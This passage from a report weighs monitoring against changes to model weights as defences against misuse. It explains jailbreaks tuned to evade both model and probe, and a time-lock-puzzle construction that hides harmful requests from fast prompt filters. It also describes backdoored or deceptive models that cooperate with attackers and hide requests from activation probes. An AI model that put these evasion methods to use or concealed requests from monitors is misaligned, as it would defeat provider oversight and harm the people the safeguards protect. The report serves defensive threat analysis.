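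### The case for monitors

Speed is the most common argument for monitoring. A provider can change a blocking threshold at once, and Anthropic trained its new classifier for Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks. Some changes to weights are also quick. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that erases 100 celebrities from an image model in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor. But after any change to the weights, the provider has reason to retest the whole model, because the change may affect answers on any subject. A new monitor needs testing only for what it blocks and misses. Monitors therefore have a large speed advantage over data filtering and a modest one over small weight edits.

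A separate monitor also leaves the model's abilities intact. How much of an advantage this is depends on the alternative, because the loss from changing weights ranges from 12 points of general knowledge with RMU to less than half a point with the best unlearning method in the table. The advantage also applies only to answers the monitor lets through. Wrongly blocking a customer's question hurts that customer more than a few points of lost accuracy would. Some monitors, such as activation watermarking, do alter the model.

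A third advantage of monitoring is that a provider can apply different rules to different customers using one model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable routed risky requests on topics such as hacking and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said these safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. If Anthropic had instead removed the knowledge from the weights, it would have needed a second model for Mythos customers.

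Other methods can now do something similar. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small add-ons that make a model behave more in line with a written set of principles. The provider replaces the weights W with

W + αΔW,

where ΔW is the add-on and α sets its strength. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and a higher value makes it more cautious. On attacks that develop over several turns, the best add-ons raised the share of attacks resisted by about 30 percentage points. They also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10–18 points and did some damage to coding and the use of tools. The tests covered only models with up to eight billion parameters. Still, a provider could use a monitor to choose α, so that a suspicious session gets a more cautious model instead of an abrupt end.

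A provider that filters training data can also treat customers differently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it serves trusted users. They found that a filtered model can still use facts supplied in the prompt, which is a weakness of filtering but would let the model use the database.

Monitors also record attempts at misuse. A provider can log prompts without a monitor, but a monitor's flags show which of millions of exchanges to review, and together they can reveal a campaign that no single exchange would. A model that refuses a request, or can no longer answer it because the knowledge was removed, does not by itself alert the provider.

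The last argument is that a monitor may catch what the model's training misses. The chance that an attack gets past both is

Pr(model complies) × Pr(monitor misses | model complies).

If a model complies with 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 20% of all attacks, 2% would get through both with independent failures. But if the monitor misses 60% of the attacks the model complies with, 6% get through.

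*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, gives some reason for optimism about monitoring. They trained probes on several layers of seven open models and found that the activations often indicated that a prompt was harmful even when the model complied. Their combined probe missed half as many harmful prompts as the model failed to refuse. If a model fails to refuse 20 of 100 harmful prompts and the probe misses 10, at most 10 get past both, even if the model complies with every prompt the probe misses.

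The probe's accuracy stayed above 94% under attack. This seems to conflict with Aremu and colleagues' finding that attackers who practise on a surrogate can usually evade an ordinary probe. However, the studies used different models, attacks and measures, and several of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues used consist of prompts for unsafe images rather than chatbot jailbreaks. The model's and monitor's failures are probably partly independent when the attacker targets only the model, and much less so when the attacker also tries to evade the monitor.

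### What a monitor can't protect

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the monitor. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that hosting puts weights at particular risk because a popular model has to run on many machines, often rented and in shared data centres, and the same file may stay in use for millions of requests. A single theft would permanently end every protection that depends on the provider's servers, for every subject. A provider that later publishes its weights would lose the same protections.

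This is the best argument for changing the model, but it supports some methods more than others. A thief can remove ordinary safety training or RMU by fine-tuning, with little effort. Data filtering resists fine-tuning much better, but O'Brien and colleagues tested it for only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $170 at an illustrative $5 per processor-hour. Somebody capable of stealing a leading model could afford to continue for far longer. The filtered models were also less capable than a leading hosted model, which might be able to infer some of the missing knowledge.

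Fine-tuning services are a middle case, because the customer can weaken the model's training, on purpose or by accident, but the provider still runs the resulting model and can check its outputs. A text filter keeps working after fine-tuning, but an activation probe may need retraining because fine-tuning can change the activations it relies on.

Monitors also add computation to every request, while NeST and pruning add none once the provider has applied them. Activation probes that need little computation have weakened this objection, but checking long written reasoning still takes a lot of computation.

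The most serious objection to monitoring is that a cheap monitor has to judge a more capable model. A large model can decode some disguised requests that a small one can't. A provider could use an equally capable monitor, but it would then pay for two large models and need a reason to trust the second more than the first.

### The impossibility result for filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this objection mathematically in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The designer can query the model freely while building the filter. Once in service, the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internals, must run significantly faster than the model, and must let ordinary prompts through.

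The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the version they use, the maker chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n with a random number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, and dividing by n. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know p and q has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help. The maker can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

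Let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 55. The slow way takes ten squarings mod 55, which give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The maker knows that (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40 and that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40. Calculating 2²⁴ mod 55 takes five multiplications and also gives 16. Even with t in the billions, the maker needs only a short calculation.

The construction hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle. The attacker encrypts the request with the solution as the key, which produces a string that looks random. The attacker then uses this string in place of the random choices that a simple text generator makes as it writes. The result is an innocent-looking prompt that a fast filter can't tell from the generator's normal output. The target model recovers the string from the text, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and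 carries it out.

The theorem shows that for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is some model for which no fast prompt filter can work. It does not show that this is true of every model. The model in the proof was built to find and solve hidden puzzles, and no provider would build such a model on purpose. Ball and colleagues accept that it is contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks.

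Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, not only filters faster than the model. However, they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public one. A secret shared between an attacker and a model is much like a backdoor, so these results are most relevant to providers that host someone else's weights.

In the first construction, the model answers the hidden request openly, so a filter on the response could still catch it. A separate theorem on output filters shows that for any model, there is another whose outputs are harmful but look the same as the first model's to every efficient filter, even one more powerful than the model. The proof uses a hypothetical judge that decides what counts as harm and can see a message hidden in the text that no efficient filter could recover. This may be reasonable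 for a business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but it is a poor fit for a weapon recipe, because a filter can read any recipe the customer can read. A last theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, and shows that a hidden request can survive edits that couldn't remove a robust watermark.

None of these theorems covers a monitor that reads activations. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's architecture and weights. In their construction, a prompt filter fails because it lacks the compute to solve the puzzle, but the model does solve it, and the decrypted request then appears somewhere in the model's computation. A probe that reads the right values at the right moment wouldn't have to solve the puzzle itself.

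That result does not prove that probes work. A model designed to deceive could store the request in a form that no small probe can detect, and a provider would have no examples on which to train one. The result is a good reason not to treat an untrusted model as safe because it is behind text filters. The experiments on jailbreaks are a much better guide when a provider runs its own model and the attacker has an ordinary account.

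### Matching methods to threats

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each threat. Most providers face several of these at once.

| Threat | Changes to the model | Monitoring | Main remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs who reuse published jailbreaks | Safety training or targeted tuning such as NeST | Cheap checks on prompts and responses | New phrasings |
| Skilled group that adapts to a hosted service | Safety training | Activation probe backed by an exchange classifier, with account closures | Attacks tuned against both model and monitor |
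| Copying, or harmful tasks split into parts | Little help for language models; altered outputs for some image models | Detection across requests and accounts | Accounts that the provider can't link |
| Public and vetted researchers who use one model | Adjustable add-ons, or filtered training data with a restricted database | Separate thresholds, with fuller logs for vetted users | Stolen or misused vetted accounts |
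| Customers who can fine-tune the model | Data filtering, with safety tuning repeated after each fine-tune | Checks on prompts and responses; probes retrained if necessary | Harm outside the filtered subjects |
| Weights that may be published or stolen | Data filtering combined with circuit breaking | Useful only until the weights leave | Long fine-tuning combined with supplied documents |
| Image service that must not depict certain subjects | Concept erasure | Checks on prompts and finished images | Damage to related subjects |
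| Image model with a possible trigger in the noise | Reconstruct the trigger, then prune whole channels | Checks on the starting noise, if users can supply it | Backdoors that don't make images alike |
| Image model with a possible trigger in the text | A model from a trusted source, if there is one | Backdoor detector and checks on finished images | Triggers that leave little internal trace |
| Language model that may cooperate with an attacker | A model from a trusted source | Activation monitoring as well as text filters | No proof that a probe would find a hidden request |
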